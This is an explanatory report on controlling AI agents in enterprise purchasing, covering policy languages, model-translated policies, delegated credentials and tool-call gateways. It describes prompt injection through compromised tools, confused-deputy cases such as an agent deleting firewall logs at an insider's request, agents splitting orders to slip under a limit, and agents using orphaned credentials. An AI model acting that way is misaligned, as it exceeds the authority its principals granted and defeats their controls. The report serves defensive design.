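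A proof covers only the facts in the request. Two orders of EUR 2,600 each satisfy the policy, and the solver finds no violation, because Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. Engineers can supply a running total as another fact, or write rules about earlier actions in a language such as Datalog, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* does (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026). The solver also cannot detect a forged entry in the approvals database or a purchase through a supplier's website.

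### Are permit and deny enough?

Joshi and colleagues argue that a verdict on an action is only part of what a governance rule demands. A company may let an agent install software, for instance, on the understanding that the head of security hears about it. Their prototype, AgenticRei, uses a deontic language, which has separate terms for what an agent may do, must do and must not do. They say that its rules "mostly cannot be expressed in current production engines". Four features carry the argument:

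- An obligation is a duty that arises because the system permitted an action.
- A dispensation waives an obligation in stated circumstances.
- A meta-policy states which of two conflicting rules prevails.
- Reasoning over classes lets one ban on reading health information cover treatment plans and genetic tests, because an ontology, a formal classification of concepts, lists both as health information.

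Their fullest example concerns a payments agent at a financial firm. A prohibition stops the agent from executing high-value transactions on its own. A permission applies if the agent presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy, and a meta-policy gives this permission priority over the prohibition. The permitted payment creates an obligation to file a Currency Transaction Report with the US Treasury's financial crime office within 15 days. A dispensation waives the report if the other party is legally exempt, and a second meta-policy gives the waiver priority over the obligation.

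The formal policy in this example does not quite match its prose description. The description requires a report only for transactions above the regulatory reporting threshold, but the policy requires one for every payment with treasury approval. The policy also has no rule permitting small payments without approval, so it would refuse them by default. These are mistakes in an illustration, and a real deployment would probably expose them quickly, but they show that even specialists in a policy language can change a rule while formalising it.

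AgenticRei converts each tool call into a subject, an action and a resource, then queries a logic engine. It denies the call if there is any internal failure. In preliminary measurements on one machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds end to end, including less than 1 millisecond for the query. That delay would hardly matter in a purchasing process that waits for managers. However, the prototype only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with the names the policy trusts but does not verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged approval bearing a trusted name would pass.

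XACML, an established policy language, already has obligations. Joshi and colleagues object that these are instructions to the enforcement point, with nothing to track whether anyone fulfils them later. That objection holds for a duty with a later deadline, such as a report due in 15 days. For a duty that the gateway can perform at once, such as writing a log entry, XACML's approach is arguably stronger, because the standard requires the enforcement point to refuse the action if it cannot fulfil the obligation. AgenticRei instead adds the text of the duty to the tool's result and relies on the agent to act on it, while a separate component tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent does nothing. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a NIST standard that stores policies as a graph, also has obligations that take effect when an event happens, according to *Extracting Next Generation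 Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026).

Rego has no construct called an obligation, but its rules can return sets of values as well as true or false. An author can therefore return duties alongside the verdict:

```
obligations contains "file_report" if {
    decision == "allow"
    input.payment.reportable
    not input.counterparty.exempt
}
```

The last line has the same effect as the dispensation. Other software would have to track the deadline, as a separate component does in AgenticRei. The workaround is clumsier in Cedar because the gateway would have to keep its own list of the duties each policy imposes.

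Joshi and colleagues' argument about classes of data is also weaker than it looks, because Cedar has entity hierarchies. They write that a Cedar author must add a condition for each type of resource or maintain a list, but a policy with the condition `resource in DataClass::"HealthInformation"` covers everything below that class at any depth. Somebody has to place each new record type under the right parent, but AgenticRei's ontology requires the same work. An ontology can also infer a record's class from its properties, but the published examples don't use this ability.

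The strongest case is for meta-policies, which set the priority between rules. In Cedar, an exception to a `forbid` has to go into that policy as an `unless` clause, so the team that wants the exception must edit a rule that may belong to another department. In AgenticRei, the priority between two rules is a separate, named object that a higher authority can own and an auditor can look up. A Rego author could build something similar, but every company would build it differently. This matters little for a single approval rule, but it would matter to a company whose finance, security and legal departments all write rules for the same agent.

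### Translating written policies with language models

Few finance managers can write Cedar, and few engineers want to formalise a 40-page purchasing policy by hand. Language models can produce a first version in seconds. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, describe a typical sequence for translation into Rego:

1. The model finds the sentences that express a policy, replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for and splits compound sentences.
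2. It extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each sentence.
3. Ordinary software compares these elements with a list of the names that the organisation uses.
4. The model writes the Rego code. Other tools check its style, compile it and run tests, which the system generates from the elements in step 2.

The rule "Purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval" would probably not get past step 3, because it does not say who is purchasing. When the system finds no subject, it stops and reports the gap to an administrator. This is inconvenient but useful, since a translator that filled in "any employee" or "the procurement agent" would be deciding who the rule applies to.

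#### Typical errors

Translators most often go wrong by leaving something out. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy report that models drop qualifiers such as "for their team". If a rule lets budget holders approve orders "for their own department" and the model drops that phrase, they can approve orders for any department. Models also leave out whole prohibitions and rely on the default denial, which works only until somebody adds a rule that permits the action.

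A distorted condition is harder to spot. "The assigned nurse" may become anyone with the role of nurse, and "above EUR 5,000" may become "EUR 5,000 or more". An exception may lift a restriction it was never meant to affect, as with the midnight payments. Models can also invent rules or fields that the source does not contain. Checking names against a list of valid ones catches an invented field, but catching an invented rule that uses only valid names requires comparing it with the source text.

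Most of these errors grant too much access. Zhou and colleagues found that policies written by GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7 per cent of the checks against excessive permission and 20.3 per cent of the checks against excessive restriction. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 39.6 and 12.4 per cent. For the procurement agent, errors that grant too much access cost more than errors that grant too little, and are less likely to produce a complaint.

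#### Checking coverage and faithfulness

A company that receives a translated policy needs to establish both coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that every requirement in the source has a rule or a recorded reason for not having one, and that every rule comes from a requirement. Faithfulness means that each rule allows and denies what the source sentence was meant to allow and deny.

AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, deals with both before it writes the final policy. It labels each sentence of the source and has a model propose a small Cedar condition for every requirement. A reviewer, either a person or another model, sees the condition in plain English next to the original sentence and approves or rejects it. If the source leaves unclear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the reviewer must decide. AutoCedar then calculates floors and ceilings from the approved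 conditions, and a model writes a policy to fit them. When a check fails, the model receives the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

A reviewer can still miss a mistake if the schema leaves out a distinction the rule needs. In one example, band members may download their album's tracks. If the schema records only a person's role as "band member", and not which band they belong to, members of every other band can download the tracks too, and no later check can detect the error. A procurement schema with the role "budget holder" but no departments would have the same defect.

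Back-translation is an easier way to check that a policy matches the original rule. A model turns the finished policy back into prose, and someone compares the result with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* uses this method and also limits the model to filling in a small, fixed template. A compiler then builds the policy from the template without using a language model.

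The coverage of automatically generated policies is easy to overstate. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate an 88-rule safety policy for medical-record agents into Cedar, and used other models and Cedar's own tools to critique the results. Other researchers had hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules. When Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 recorded runs that complied with those 23 rules, the generated policies blocked 167 of them. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to wider coverage. But across the three sets of runs on ordinary tasks, the policies stopped 253 of the 259 runs that contained an attempt to change a record. A policy that refused all changes would have scored slightly higher. The experiment did not test whether an agent could still do its work under the generated policies.

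#### Measured accuracy

In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models derive policies from the code, comments and documentation of 228 public software projects. The table compares their results with those of the studies that start from prose.

| Study | Material and models | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, *Prose2Policy* | 485 sentences to Rego | Compiles; passes generated tests | 371 of 389 accepted sentences compiled; of those, 82.2% passed tests of allowed requests and 98.9% tests of denied ones |
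| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, *Structured Decomposition* | 372 sentences to Rego; Claude | Compiles, meets style rules and passes both types of test | 50.3% in stages, 15.3% with a single prompt |
| Vatsa and colleagues | 200 constructed requirements to Cedar; GPT-6-Luna | Allows exactly the same requests as a reference policy | 89.0% with AutoCedar, 66.0% with direct generation |
| Zhou and colleagues | 375 constructed requirements to Cedar | Passes every floor, ceiling and liveness check | GPT-6 Astra 33.6%, Claude Opus 5 30.7%, a specially trained Qwen3.5-9B 46.9% |
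| *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* | 714 sentences to NGAC; open-weight models | Exact match with an annotation; faithful to the sentence | 30–64% exact, 95.7% faithful |
| Mostofa and colleagues | 228 software projects; several models | Agrees with test cases from a different model | OpenFGA 98.2–99.6%, Cedar 82.0–86.5%, Rego 76.3–80.2% |

The percentages measure different things. In the NGAC study, requiring an exact match with an annotation would have rejected many outputs that expressed the sentence correctly in another form. Tests, by contrast, can accept incorrect policies. A policy that denies everything passes every test of denied requests, and if the tests and the policy come from the same extraction, both omit any clause it missed, so the tests cannot detect the omission. Mostofa and colleagues used different models for the tests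 and the policies, and a manual review of 390 test cases found 91.5 to 96.9 per cent of them correct. They warn that both models may still make the same errors because they work from the same evidence.

Refusals account for much of the gap between the staged system's 50.3 per cent and the single prompt's 15.3 per cent in *Structured Decomposition*. With a single prompt, Claude produced code for only 77 of the 372 sentences. On those 77, the staged system succeeded for 90.9 per cent and the single prompt for 74.0 per cent, a much smaller difference. The staged system also did better on prohibitions, with seven of eight correct against three of eight, but eight cases are too few to support a conclusion.

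Valid policy code is often wrong. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9 per cent of Zhou and colleagues' requirements, and Claude Opus 5 did so for all of them, but about two thirds of their policies were incorrect. Both models had one attempt and no feedback. A fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B started at 46.4 per cent correct. When it was given counterexamples from the solver, it reached 73.6 per cent after one round of repair and 76.8 per cent after two. When it was told only that it had failed, it reached just 50.4 per cent.

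Training on one organisation's rules helped even more. A small model solved 7.8 per cent of test cases from one invented organisation before this training and 94.9 per cent after training on 1,024 examples. But few companies have a thousand verified examples, and this organisation had only six actions. The benchmark also leaves out rules that depend on running totals, unless a stored field already supplies them, so it doesn't cover an agent that splits an order in two.

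The difference between the 66 per cent for direct generation in *AutoCedar* and the 34 per cent or less in *RAISE* probably reflects harder requirements and a different standard of success at least as much as the models. In both studies, models also helped to write the requirements, which were more explicit than most company policies, so results on real documents could well be worse. Earlier work suggests that models which reason before answering are better at writing policies. Vatsa and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment, where models reconstructed policies from descriptions, reasoning models preserved the meaning in 93.7 per cent of cases and other models in 45.8 per cent.

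Developers' handwritten policies aren't perfect either. In Mostofa and colleagues' projects, between 40.6 and 55.7 per cent of them, depending on the policy language, failed that language's official validator. A company may realistically be choosing between a generated policy that someone checks and an unchecked handwritten one.

Of AutoCedar's 200 cases, 197 ended with a policy that satisfied every check, but 19 of those policies were still wrong. In all 19, the solver's proof was correct, but the floors or ceilings it checked the policy against misstated the requirement, most often by requiring access that the reference policy denied.

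### A question for finance

The ten monitors cost EUR 4,300 before tax and EUR 5,203 with tax, and a translator cannot tell from the rule which price to use. One engineer could store the net price in `totalCents` and another the gross price. Both could use the same Cedar policy and pass the same checks but get opposite decisions on the monitors.

More evidence may not settle whether the limit includes tax. A system like Reparo might find that the ordering software stores prices without tax, but that is a programmer's design choice and doesn't show what the people who set the limit intended. Past approvals may be inconsistent. A model may choose the reading that is right for most companies, but it has no authority to set this company's limit.

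Whether the limit should apply to the net or the gross price depends on its purpose. A company that reclaims value-added tax may care about the net price, because that is what it ultimately pays. A hospital that cannot reclaim the tax has reason to use the gross price. Finance wrote the limit, so finance must decide. The head of procurement owns the control and should make sure that the engineer applies the decision.

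Software can at least turn the question into one that finance staff can answer. If the schema contains prices with and without VAT, an engineer can write the rule both ways and have the solver look for an order on which the two versions disagree, such as ten monitors for EUR 4,300 plus VAT. A manager who cannot read Cedar can still say whether the agent may place that order without approval. The answer belongs in the purchasing policy itself, as "above EUR 5,000 excluding VAT" or "including VAT", because the next person to translate the policy into Cedar will start from that wording.

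## Giving agents identities, credentials and limited authority

The Cedar version of the approval rule applies only when the principal is `Agent::"procurement"`, but Cedar cannot check that a request really came from that agent. The gateway identifies the agent from the credential sent with the request and passes that identity to Cedar. A credential is something a person or program uses to prove an identity or a permission, such as a password, a key or a signed token.

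To apply purchasing rules, a system usually needs to know who the agent is working for and what task it was given, as well as the agent's name. If budget holders may approve orders only for their own departments, the system has to know which person the agent represents, and it needs the same information to stop people from approving their own requests. The task limits what the agent may do for that person. An agent that a facilities manager has asked to replace ten monitors shouldn't also renew a software contract, even if the manager has the authority to renew it.

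### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose the facilities manager is called Marta. The company could let the agent use Marta's login, put it on a service account that several programs share, or give it its own identity and let Marta delegate some of her authority to it.

The easiest option is to let the agent use Marta's login. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, people commonly give agents their personal and company credentials. Agents can also get credentials without being given them. *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, 2026) points out that an agent running on a laptop typically inherits whatever its user can access, often including files, the network and credentials in memory. If Marta is a budget holder, an agent with her login could submit an order for EUR 6,200 and then approve it. The gateway would find a valid approval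 from a budget holder and let the order through.

A service account is a login for software. When several programs share one, it needs enough permissions for all of them, so an agent using it also gets permissions that only the other programs need. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that, on a tight deadline, puts a procurement assistant on an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find contracts awarded without competition, renewals at outdated prices and changes to suppliers' bank details that the finance system approved automatically. The EUR 5,000 check applies to orders, so it would not have caught the changed bank details. Investigators have only a mixture of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs to work out what happened.

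With its own identity and delegated authority, the agent can do only what three separate limits all allow:

A(effective) = A(Marta) ∩ A(agent) ∩ A(delegated)

If the company has never given any agent permission to approve orders, the agent cannot approve them, even if Marta can. While working for Marta, the agent can order only for her department, though it may have permission to order for all of them.

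| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Who appears in the log | How to cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's own login | Everything Marta can do | Marta, whether or not she acted | Change Marta's credentials |
| Shared service account | Everything the account can do | The account, with no person and no particular program | Disable the account for every program that uses it |
| Own identity with delegated authority | Only what all three limits allow | The agent and Marta | Revoke the agent's identity or Marta's delegation |

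An agent can use delegated authority only if a person delegates it. An agent that reorders printer paper every Sunday night without a request from anyone therefore has to act on its own authority. Bradshaw recommends giving agents a named sponsor and a limited mandate. For the paper orders, that could mean one accountable employee, one supplier and a monthly maximum.

### A delegated order, step by step

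Companies can build delegation on OAuth, a standard that lets an application obtain limited access to a system without learning the user's password. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list it among the standards that could apply to agents. It is also the main authorization method in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol through which agents find and call tools. An order for Marta's monitors could go through these steps:

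1. **The agent gets an identity.** The company's servers use SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it. SPIRE checks facts about the running program, such as which machine it is on, and issues a short-lived signed credential with the agent's name. Engineers call this workload identity, because a workload is a running program.
2. **Marta consents.** She signs in on the company's login page and agrees that the agent may submit orders for her. The authorization server, which issues tokens, records her consent and gives the agent a token that represents it. An administrator could instead consent for all employees, but Marta might then not know what the agent can do in her name.
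3. **The agent exchanges tokens.** It sends the authorization server Marta's token and its own credential, and asks for a new token for the purchasing system. The server should refuse unless Marta may place orders and the company allows this agent to act for her.
4. **The server issues a narrow token.** It signs the token so that nobody can change the contents unnoticed.
5. **The purchasing system checks the token.** Its gateway verifies the signature, the intended recipient, the expiry time and the permitted operation. It then passes the identities of Marta and the agent to the policy engine, together with the order total and any approval.

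The contents of the token from step 4 might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "marta",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/procurement-agent"
  },
  "aud": "https://purchasing.company.example",
  "scope": "orders.submit",
  "iat": 1796637600,
  "exp": 1796637900
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server. The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent as the current actor. The audience, `aud`, is the only system that may accept the token, so the contract archive should reject it. The scope limits the token to submitting orders. The last two numbers are times in seconds that give the token a five-minute lifetime.

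The token establishes that the agent may submit orders for Marta, but an order for EUR 6,200 would still need a budget holder's approval. The identity in step 1 covers only the program, not what the program has read, so SPIRE would issue the same credential to an agent whose last document contained a prompt injection.

The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, also permits a token without the `act` field, an arrangement called impersonation. The purchasing system then cannot tell the agent from Marta, so the log attributes the agent's orders to her, as it does when the agent uses her login. A company can therefore use OAuth throughout and still not know which orders an agent placed.

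### Stolen and forgotten credentials

Anyone who holds an ordinary bearer token can use it. The same is true of a static API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request to another system. NIST warns that agents carry these credentials across networks and tools, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. API keys also usually grant broad access to a service, so a thief who takes a key from a catalogue-search tool might be able to do much more than search.

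Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, ties a token to a private key. The agent signs a proof with that key for every request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Both the authorization server and the receiving system must support DPoP, and the company has to protect the private keys. DPoP does not help against prompt injection, because the agent itself makes the harmful request and signs a valid proof for it.

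NIST acknowledges that a long-lived key or token is often the fastest way to get a trial agent working. Such a key can easily stay in place after the trial becomes a permanent service. NIST says overly broad access is a long-standing problem and expects agents to make it worse, but gives no figures for how common such access is.

A narrow token also does little to limit an agent that can find credentials with broader access. NIST notes that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may find orphaned credentials, which nobody uses or manages any more, and use them to gain further privileges. If the procurement agent can read a folder containing an old administrator key for the purchasing system, it can do anything that key allows. Before deployment, the company should search the folders the agent can read and revoke any credentials it finds there.

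### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output to the billing file in that directory. The user didn't have permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

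Agents are easy to confuse in this way because they take instructions in ordinary language from many sources. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company's procurement agent has more privileges than it needs, and the company evaluates them only at initial deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then reaches the agent through a compromised tool. The attacker doesn't need permission to change contracts or approve payments, because carefully worded requests make the agent use its own permissions.

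In a simpler case from the same guidance, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group allowed to do so. Delegated authority would prevent this. If the agent had to use a token for the insider, its effective permissions would exclude deleting firewall logs and the system would refuse.

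Delegation helps less in the procurement scenario. An agent that holds only Marta's token for submitting orders cannot change a contract or approve a payment. But the attacker could still use the compromised tool to give it a false quote, and the agent might then buy overpriced monitors that Marta is entitled to order. Delegation also doesn't stop other agents from trusting false information from this one, because a token can establish who sent a message but not whether its contents are true.

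### Permissions that have gone stale

In the guidance's second scenario about permissions, an agent sorts customer support tickets and uses internal tools to look up accounts. The company connects a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on cached authorisation decisions (stored answers from earlier checks), so the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions that should require a check on every request. Poor segmentation then lets the attacker reach the billing and refund agents.

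The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a fresh check at each request, but this would not be enough if the check only covered the permission granted at start-up. The component had broad access from the start, so the check would still allow the attacker's request unless someone had noticed the attack and revoked that access. The check has to use facts specific to the request. For example, the system could allow a change to a customer's account only if that customer has an open ticket, the agent is assigned to it and the ticket concerns the account. The attacker's request to change some other customer's account would then fail.

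Marta's token is itself a cached decision. If she moves to another department a minute after the server issues it, the agent can keep ordering for her old department for another four minutes, unless the purchasing system looks up her current role. Checking her role in the staff directory at every order prevents this, but then the purchasing system cannot take orders when the directory is down.

Short-lived tokens are harder to use for long tasks. If the agent emails four suppliers and waits three days for quotes, its token expires long before it can order. The company can store a longer-lived refresh token that the agent uses to get new short-lived ones, but the refresh token would be more useful to a thief than any of the tokens it produces. Or the agent can ask Marta to consent again, which takes her time and gets her used to clicking "allow" without reading. South's *Identity Management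 for Agentic AI* treats this as a separate use case, called durable delegated authority. A reasonable compromise for procurement would be to give the agent longer-lived permission to read quotes but require a new token for the order.

### What a scope leaves out

A scope such as `orders.submit` names a system and an operation but not the reason for the order, so the same token covers ten monitors and ten espresso machines. Similarly, `contracts.read` lets the agent look up a price whether it will give that price to Marta or, because of a prompt injection, send it to a competitor.

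Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), another extension of OAuth, replace the short label with a structured description. For the monitors, the company could define one like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "actions": ["submit"],
  "supplier": "V-1042",
  "item": "monitor",
  "max_quantity": 10,
  "max_net_cents": 430000
}]
```

The agent could not use this token to buy espresso machines or to buy monitors from another supplier. It could still order ten monitors twice before the token expired, unless the purchasing system marked the permission as used after one order. The agent can request the token only after choosing a supplier, so Marta cannot grant it when she assigns the task. Somebody also has to define the token's fields, and the purchasing system has to enforce them. The company would have to repeat that work for contracts, email and every other tool.

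Even this description leaves out the purpose, which is to replace broken monitors. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. An agent could attach a sentence of explanation to each request, but the model writing it may have misunderstood the task or followed an injected instruction. A repair ticket in a system that the agent cannot edit would be better evidence of the purpose.

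An agent also accumulates scopes as engineers connect it to more tools. For example, it might get `contracts.read` for the contract archive and `email.send` for the mail server. Each permission is sensible for its own tool, but together they let the agent email confidential prices to anyone. Reviewers can't see this from any single token, because each token lists only the permissions for its own audience. Someone has to keep a list of every permission the agent can obtain and review the combination whenever the agent gets a new tool.

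Data can accumulate in the same way. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it, and whether the user may see the result. For example, the whole facilities team may have access to each of the orders for removal vans, packing crates and a short lease elsewhere. An agent that combines them in a summary could reveal that an office is about to close.

Joshi and colleagues explain that OAuth tokens can establish who an agent is and for whom it acts, but not which authority's credential a policy should accept for a particular action. The company's gateway might receive two correctly signed approvals for a payment, one from the treasury department and one from the team that runs the agent. A policy has to specify that only treasury's approval counts for payments.

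### Authority that shrinks when agents delegate

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent. The procurement agent could, for example, ask a quote-reading agent to extract prices from supplier documents. If it simply passed on its token for Marta, the quote reader could submit orders too. It is also the agent most exposed to prompt injection, since it spends its time reading text from outsiders. It should get a new token that only lets it read the quotes. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation, and the rule is that each agent's delegated authority must be a subset of the previous one's:

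A(quote reader) ⊆ A(procurement agent) ⊆ A(Marta)

Token exchange can produce the narrower token. The token's `act` field can contain another `act` field, recording that the quote reader is acting for the procurement agent, which is acting for Marta. But RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. The chain is useful for audits but doesn't limit authority, so the authorization server has to do that when it issues each token. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the context of the original request through the whole chain so that authority can shrink at each step.

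The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges. It also recommends that any delegation an agent starts without approval have an explicit expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. It warns that an agent that fully trusts another can be affected if the other is compromised.

Requiring permissions to shrink with each delegation conflicts with one good reason for having several agents, which is to keep their permissions separate. A company may give payment permissions to a payment agent but not to the procurement agent. If the payment agent could use only permissions that the procurement agent also has, it could never pay anyone. It therefore needs its own authority, which makes it a possible confused deputy. The company can limit this risk by letting the procurement agent make only one kind of request, such as "pay invoice 8812", and having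 the payment agent's gateway check the invoice against the order and the delivery record. A free-text message such as "please pay this supplier" would give an attacker far more ways to manipulate the payment agent.

### What the remedies cost

Separate identities need upkeep. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running and refuse any agent or key that is not on it. This works well for one procurement agent that runs for months, but Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may run for only minutes, act for several people within a single task and delegate work to subagents. No employee could register such agents by hand, so the software that starts them has to register them and remove them from the registry when they finish. That software needs strong protection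 because anyone who controls it can create trusted agents.

For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which the agent receives only when it needs them, and a fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call. The main drawbacks for the company are the engineering work and its dependence on the authorization server. If that server went down, the agent could not place orders. Engineers cache decisions and extend expiry times partly to avoid such interruptions.

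Adapting old business software may be the most expensive part of giving agents identities and limited authority. A purchasing system that accepts only a username and password cannot read a token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. The usual workaround is to put a gateway in front that checks the token and then logs in with a service account. The purchasing system's own log will still show only that account, so auditors have to match its entries with the gateway's log. The company must also keep the password from the agent, which could otherwise log in without the gateway.

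Agents on employees' laptops need a different approach. NIST suggests running them in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where they can execute code but have little access to anything else. Developers often prefer local agents because these agents have broad access, so some will look for ways around the sandbox.

A company that can't afford all of these measures should probably start by giving each agent its own identity and recording the person it acts for. NIST argues that existing standards support short-lived credentials and tokens that are tightly scoped and restricted to one audience. Detailed descriptions of each permitted order can wait until the company knows which of its systems would cause the most damage.

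### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposes a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The project would eventually produce a practical guide, but for now the paper asks for public advice and offers no guidance. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, it considers OpenID Connect for signing in, SCIM for creating and removing identities across systems, and NGAC for access rules.

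They ask much of what a company would want to know before it starts, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need, and how to bind a person's approval to the agent that acts on it. They also propose tracking where prompts and other inputs come from, so that a policy could treat a request differently if it resulted from a supplier's email.

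The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session in November. Drawing on those comments, NIST concluded in its August post that most of the problems were old ones, such as shared passwords and permanent keys. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth (2026) continued the series of posts in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

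A reader's comment under the August post describes a problem that better credentials may not solve. The reader argues that a company can know every identity and have only valid authorizations, yet still lose track of whether the agent is acting within the intent and authority it originally received. Marta's agent could hold a valid token for submitting orders and, twenty steps into the task, use it for something she never asked for.

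The demonstration project was still a plan at the time of the November announcement. Its first phase will cover agents inside companies, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and will exclude external agents from untrusted sources. That phase therefore won't advise a company on how to identify, for example, a supplier's sales agent that negotiates with the company's procurement agent.

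## Checking each tool call before it runs

Marta's agent holds a valid token for submitting orders, but the token doesn't show whether the next order breaks the EUR 5,000 rule or is related to her monitors. To find out, the company has to examine the order after the model requests it and before the purchasing system receives it.

### One order at the gateway

Suppose finance has decided that the limit includes value-added tax, so the ten monitors, at EUR 5,203, need approval. The agent overlooks this and tries to submit the order anyway:

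```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "submit_order",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "V-1042",
      "item": "monitor",
      "quantity": 10,
      "unit_price_cents": 43000
    }
  }
}
```

1. The gateway intercepts the request and reads the identities of Marta and the agent from the token.
2. It reads the arguments and rejects the call if the supplier is missing or the quantity is negative. It calculates the total itself, because a mistake in the model's arithmetic could otherwise bring the order under the limit.
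3. It looks up the facts that the call doesn't contain. The vendor database lists V-1042 as approved, but the approvals database has no entry for this order.
4. The policy engine applies the rule to these facts and returns "escalate".
5. The gateway holds the order and contacts a budget holder. If the budget holder approves, the gateway repeats the check and forwards the order, using a password for the purchasing system that the agent never sees.
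6. In the meantime, the agent receives a message in place of the tool's normal result.

The wording of that message matters because the model reads it before choosing its next step. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) returns the reason for the refusal, with an instruction to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This works well when the agent has picked the wrong tool. But an agent told that its order is EUR 203 over the limit and that it should try other arguments may well split it into two orders of five monitors each. For this rule, a better message would be that the order is waiting for a budget holder and that the agent should not resubmit it, whole or in parts. The model may ignore this message, so the company also needs a rule that takes earlier orders into account.

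### Why tool servers make a gateway practical

The request above follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP, the owner of a system runs a server that offers the system's operations as tools, and any compatible agent can connect to it. The agent first sends a "tools/list" message and receives each tool's name, description and inputs. It then sends a "tools/call" message each time it uses a tool.

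Because all calls have the same format, one gateway can read requests for the purchasing system, the contract archive and the mail server. The agent connects to the gateway as it would to a tool server, and the gateway connects to the real servers as an agent would. To add the gateway, the company often only has to change an address in the agent's settings.

A gateway can also filter the list of tools the model sees. Amazon's AgentCore gateway omits any tool that the current policies would always refuse, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. AWS's claim that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists is slightly too strong, because a model could guess a tool's name or read it in a document. The gateway would still refuse the call.

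MCP standardises the format of a tool call but not what the call does. A tool named `submit_order` might send a binding order on one server and save a draft on another. Somebody has to find out what each tool does before writing a rule for it, and check again when the server's owner changes the tool.

### Where to put the check

A company can check a tool call at a gateway or elsewhere. The location determines what information the check can use and how an action might bypass it.

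| Location | What the check can see | What can go round it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | The call and the whole conversation | Code that the agent writes and runs in the same process |
| The agent framework | Every call the framework handles, including built-in tools | Actions inside a program that a tool runs |
| A gateway in front of the tool servers | The tool, its arguments and the caller's identity | Built-in tools and connections that don't use the gateway |
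| The target system | The order as the system will process it, with current records | Commitments the agent makes elsewhere, such as by email |

Kaptein and colleagues object to checks in the agent's own code because nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. AWS accepts that such checks are harder to defeat than written instructions to the model, but points out that they become hard to manage when spread across many tools and services.

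A check built into an agent framework, the software library used to build an agent, can cover more of the agent's actions than a check at a gateway. Shi and colleagues offer Progent in both forms. The framework version takes a few lines of code and covers the agent's built-in tools. The other version is a proxy that works like a gateway. It requires no change to the agent, but it misses any built-in tool that doesn't use MCP. A company that bought its agent from a vendor may be unable to change the code and so have to use the proxy.

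The target system is the best place to enforce many simple rules, provided the company can change it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined a cheap agent in a customer-service test whose tools would carry out forbidden changes. In 78 per cent of the agent's failures, the database ended up in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. Checking each proposed change against the current database prevented known violations of this kind. These checks added little in a retail test whose tools already enforced their own rules.

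If the purchasing system already holds every order above EUR 5,000, a gateway adds little for that rule. It is still useful for rules specific to agents, because an old purchasing system may not be able to tell the agent from Marta.

### How current products do it

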